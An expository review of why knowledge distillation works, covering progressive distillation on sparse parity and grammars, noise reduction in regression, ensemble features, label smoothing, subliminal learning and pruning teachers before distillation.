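In progressive distillation, the student learns from a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its training. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied why this can work better than learning only from the finished teacher. Its main test was sparse parity, the problem others had used to prove limits on learning with little memory.

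Each input had 100 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the label depended on the product of six of them. The network had to find the six positions and then learn to multiply the numbers there. Finding the positions is the hard part, because no single number helps predict the label by itself. Whatever value one of the six has, their product is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

The teacher had 50,000 neurons in its hidden layer and the student had 100. Every training step used a new example. The teacher made almost no progress until about step 9.7 million, then became accurate by about step 10.8 million. A student that learned from checkpoints of the teacher saved every 100,000 steps learned about as fast as wide networks. Students that learned from labels or from the finished teacher learned more slowly.

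One intermediate checkpoint was enough for a student to reach 100 per cent accuracy if it came from the middle of the teacher's period of rapid improvement, but not if it came from the beginning or end. Each student learned from a single checkpoint for a million steps and then from the finished teacher.

A smaller example shows what the student can learn from an imperfect teacher. Suppose that only two inputs matter and that the half-trained teacher gets one of the four cases wrong:

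| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If we multiply the correct answer by x₁ and average over the four cases, we get 0, so this average doesn't show that x₁ matters. With the teacher's answers, the average is 0.5. The averages for x₂ are the same, while an irrelevant third input would average 0 with either set of answers. The student can therefore find the two relevant inputs one at a time, but only while the teacher still makes its mistake.

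Panigrahi and colleagues found this pattern in the real teacher. During the rapid improvement, the teacher's outputs were much more strongly correlated with the six relevant inputs than with the others, and these correlations faded with further training. They used a temperature of 0.0001, at which the teacher's output is almost the same as its best answer, so softened probabilities can't explain the benefit.

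Progressive distillation can also provably reduce the number of examples a student needs by a large amount. Detecting a correlation of size c takes on the order of 1/c² examples. For a parity of k inputs, the correlations in a suitable teacher checkpoint are at least of order 1/k, so the student can find the relevant inputs with about k² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a finished teacher, any remaining correlations are about as small as its error.

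For a fixed k and a fixed target error, the total number of examples the student needs grows roughly as d² with two checkpoints, where d is the number of inputs. With only a very accurate finished teacher, it grows at least as fast as d^(k−1). When k = 6, ten times as many inputs require about 100 times as many examples with two checkpoints and at least 100,000 times as many with only the finished teacher. These totals exclude the examples used to train the teacher. The proof also assumes large batches and layers trained one after the other, whereas the experiments used one example per step.

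### Easier search or temporary information

The parity experiments support the optimisation explanation, because the teacher's width helped it find the relevant inputs. Panigrahi and colleagues compare extra neurons to parallel searches. But the student succeeded with only 100 neurons throughout, so a small network may not need extra directions to move in if a large one has already made the problem easier.

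The experiments also show that a network can contain useful information during training that is missing from its final outputs. This resembles the storage explanation, except that the teacher's correlations reflect a partly learned rule rather than details of past examples, and the teacher didn't have to keep them for later use. They also take little room to store, since specifying six positions out of 100 takes about 30 bits. Even the student could easily hold that much, but it had difficulty finding the positions.

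### Progressive distillation in language

Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar sequence in language models. They first trained models to fill in hidden tokens in artificial sentences generated by a grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences from phrases and phrases from smaller parts. The teacher had 32 attention heads in each layer and the student had eight.

The teacher's loss barely changed for the first 5 per cent of training, dropped quickly over the next 20 per cent, and then fell slowly. To see which tokens mattered, the researchers hid the neighbours of a missing token and measured how much the teacher's prediction changed. The teacher's dependence on close neighbours peaked midway through the rapid drop, and it then used distant context more. The checkpoint from that peak was the most useful intermediate teacher. Students that learned from successive checkpoints improved faster,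 used long contexts better and represented larger phrases more accurately.

The same phases appeared when the researchers trained a 12-layer model on Wikipedia and books. Progressive distillation again helped a student one-third as wide predict hidden words more accurately.

The benefit of progressive distillation shrank as students trained for longer. It was also smaller in models that predict the next token when more tokens counted towards the loss. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that predicting every token may already lead a model from easy patterns to harder ones. With one grammar, the student's accuracy levelled off at 84 per cent, and progressive distillation gave it little advantage after the first 500 steps. These results suggest that the teacher's checkpoints mainly help a student learn sooner, not reach a higher final accuracy.

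### Reaching the same solution sooner

In the experiments behind the distillation scaling laws, a student couldn't outperform a model trained the ordinary way when both had enough data. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, proved a matching result for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. In their setup, the teacher uses all the inputs and the student uses only some. The student's weights approach the same values whether it learns from labels or from the teacher's outputs, but they have less random error when it learns from the teacher's outputs.

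The regression with 30 features illustrates the size of the benefit. A ten-feature student leaves out signal with a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 0.1. Suppose the teacher has the ideal weights for all 30 features. If the student takes the average of its weights over t single-pass steps, the variance of each averaged weight is approximately

(1 + 0.1)/t with labels, and 1/t with the teacher's outputs

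The student therefore needs 9 per cent fewer examples with the teacher. If the noise variance were 1, it would need half as many. Distillation removes the noise but leaves signal that the student can't fit. Fitting all 30 features and then pruning accounts for that signal but leaves the noise.

Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on GPT-2 models. They grouped web text by how uncertain a model's predictions were and trained a small model on each group, with or without a larger model as its teacher. With the teacher, the small model reached a given loss in fewer steps on every group, and the reduction was largest for the least predictable text. This supports their theory that the teacher helps by removing random variation.

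They describe the benefit as one of optimisation because training is faster, but of the three explanations, it is closer to estimation. Their regression models have no bad local minima, and the student learns faster because its targets are less noisy. Noise can't explain the parity results, since those labels were always correct, so distillation probably helps for more than one reason.

### Several features for each class

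Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, study the case where every network fits its training data perfectly. The teacher is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. The ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members, even when they have the same architecture and training data, and a single student can achieve much of the same improvement.

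Their explanation is that a class often has several recognisable features, and a network may learn only one of them. Suppose 80 per cent of car photographs show both wheels and headlights, 10 per cent show only wheels, and 10 per cent show only headlights. If a network happens to learn wheels first, it classifies 90 per cent of the cars correctly. Those photographs then have almost no effect on the gradient, and the other 10 per cent are too few to teach the network about headlights. It memorises them individually, so it gets every training image right but still fails on new cars without visible wheels.

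Depending on their random starting weights, some networks learn to recognise cars by their wheels and others by their headlights, so a large enough ensemble recognises both features. A student can learn both from the ensemble because images also contain faint traces of other classes. If a cat's eyes look slightly like headlights, the ensemble gives "car" a small probability. To reproduce that probability, a student that already recognises wheels also has to learn to recognise headlights, which it would not need to do if it were trained only on the label "cat".

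Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for two-layer networks and data with the required structure. In their theorem, the student's error is at most about a fiftieth of that of a network trained on labels. The gains in real networks were much smaller. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, they report these accuracies:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 71.66% |
| Ten networks trained separately, then averaged | 76.85% |
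| Ten networks added together and trained as one | 68.88% |
| One student of the ten separate networks | 73.74% |
| One student of a single identical network | 73.14% |

In the third row, training ten networks as one gave the model about ten times as many parameters as a single network, but it did worse. The ensemble's advantage therefore came from training its members separately, not from having more parameters. So the theory explains well why outputs can teach a student more than labels, but it is weak evidence that one large dense teacher helps. In the theory, memorising examples also makes up for a missing feature without helping the network learn it, which is the reverse of what would support the storage explanation.

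### Fewer features and softer targets

More recent measurements seem at first to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without a ResNet-152 teacher. They identified features from patterns of activity in the last hidden layer and counted how many each network used. Networks trained without a teacher used about 71 features per image, students used about 60, and teachers used about 59.

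The two accounts may still be compatible. Many of the features in the networks trained on labels appeared in only a few images, as expected if those networks had memorised individual examples. The students had fewer of these rare features and shared more features with the teachers. The students could have learned more of the features that define a class while using fewer features overall, but Kang and Kim didn't test this directly.

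*What Do Students Learn?* also reports that some of the teacher's information about similar classes was available without a teacher. The pattern of mistakes made by networks trained on labels had a correlation of about 0.85 with the small probabilities that the teachers gave to wrong classes.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar change in language models. Distilled students relied on fewer strong interactions between parts of the input, and more of these interactions matched the teacher's.

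Some of the benefit may come from softer targets. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, concludes that distillation works partly like label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the right class to all the others. But softer targets don't explain all of the benefit. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that teachers trained with label smoothing could be more accurate and still produce worse students. One such teacher had an error rate of 0.59 per cent on handwritten digits, but its student's was 0.91 per cent. Smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, so the teacher's outputs lost information about which classes resemble one another.

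### How much outputs can carry

A model's outputs can pass on information that has no visible connection to the task. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a language model that preferred owls and generated sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues report that this happened only when both models started from the same base model.

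A simpler version of the experiment used MNIST. The teacher had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs, and only the ten were used in its training. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to reproduce the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It saw no digits or labels, but it classified more than 50 per cent of the test digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Without shared initial weights, the method didn't work.

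The extra outputs carry this information because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. When the teacher learns to recognise digits, changes in those layers also change the extra outputs. Suppose both networks start with weights w₀ and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given noise image, let g be the gradient of an extra output at w₀. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately g·Δ, and one step on half the squared error changes the student's weights by

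η (g·Δ) g

The inner product of this step with Δ is η(g·Δ)², which is never negative. For example, if Δ = (0.3, 0.1) and g = (1, 2), then g·Δ is 0.5 and the student moves in the direction (0.5, 1). Both of its weights move the same way as the teacher's did. If the networks had started from different weights, their gradients would differ and the argument would fail.

This argument covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that on MNIST the student's steps kept pointing slightly in a useful direction throughout training, and that this contributed to what it learned. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained only the student's biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. Accuracy stayed near 10 per cent, so the effect depends on changes to the connection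 weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the language-model version of the effect to a method of training small adapters, but the MNIST experiment trained all the student's weights.

These results show that a few outputs can reveal a lot about what a teacher has learned, so in principle a student could pick up information stored in a large network even if it seemed unrelated to those outputs. But the effect can't explain most cases in which a small student benefits from a large teacher, because networks of different shapes can't share all their initial weights. Also, the student in the MNIST experiment gained a skill that the teacher had already learned, not details of old examples that the teacher had stored but not yet used.

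### Pruning the teacher first

Removing a trained teacher's surplus weights can make it a better teacher, which suggests that those weights did not contain information its students needed. In *Prune Your Model Before Distill It*, Park and No (2021) found cases in which pruned teachers produced better students than the original networks did. *PrUE* (2022) likewise reports that sparse teachers usually produced better students than dense ones.

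Park and No argue that pruning acts as regularisation, and they prove that a pruned teacher can reduce the student's error on new data. *PrUE* prunes teachers to make their predictions less certain. Pruning may also leave the teacher with a function that is easier for a small student to match, which would reduce the capacity gap.

These results fit the storage explanation, which predicts that a network no longer needs old traces once it has learned from them. But pruning could help just as much if the surplus weights had only made the search easier or had memorised errors. To find out whether those weights had stored anything useful, researchers would have to test them before the teacher finished learning.
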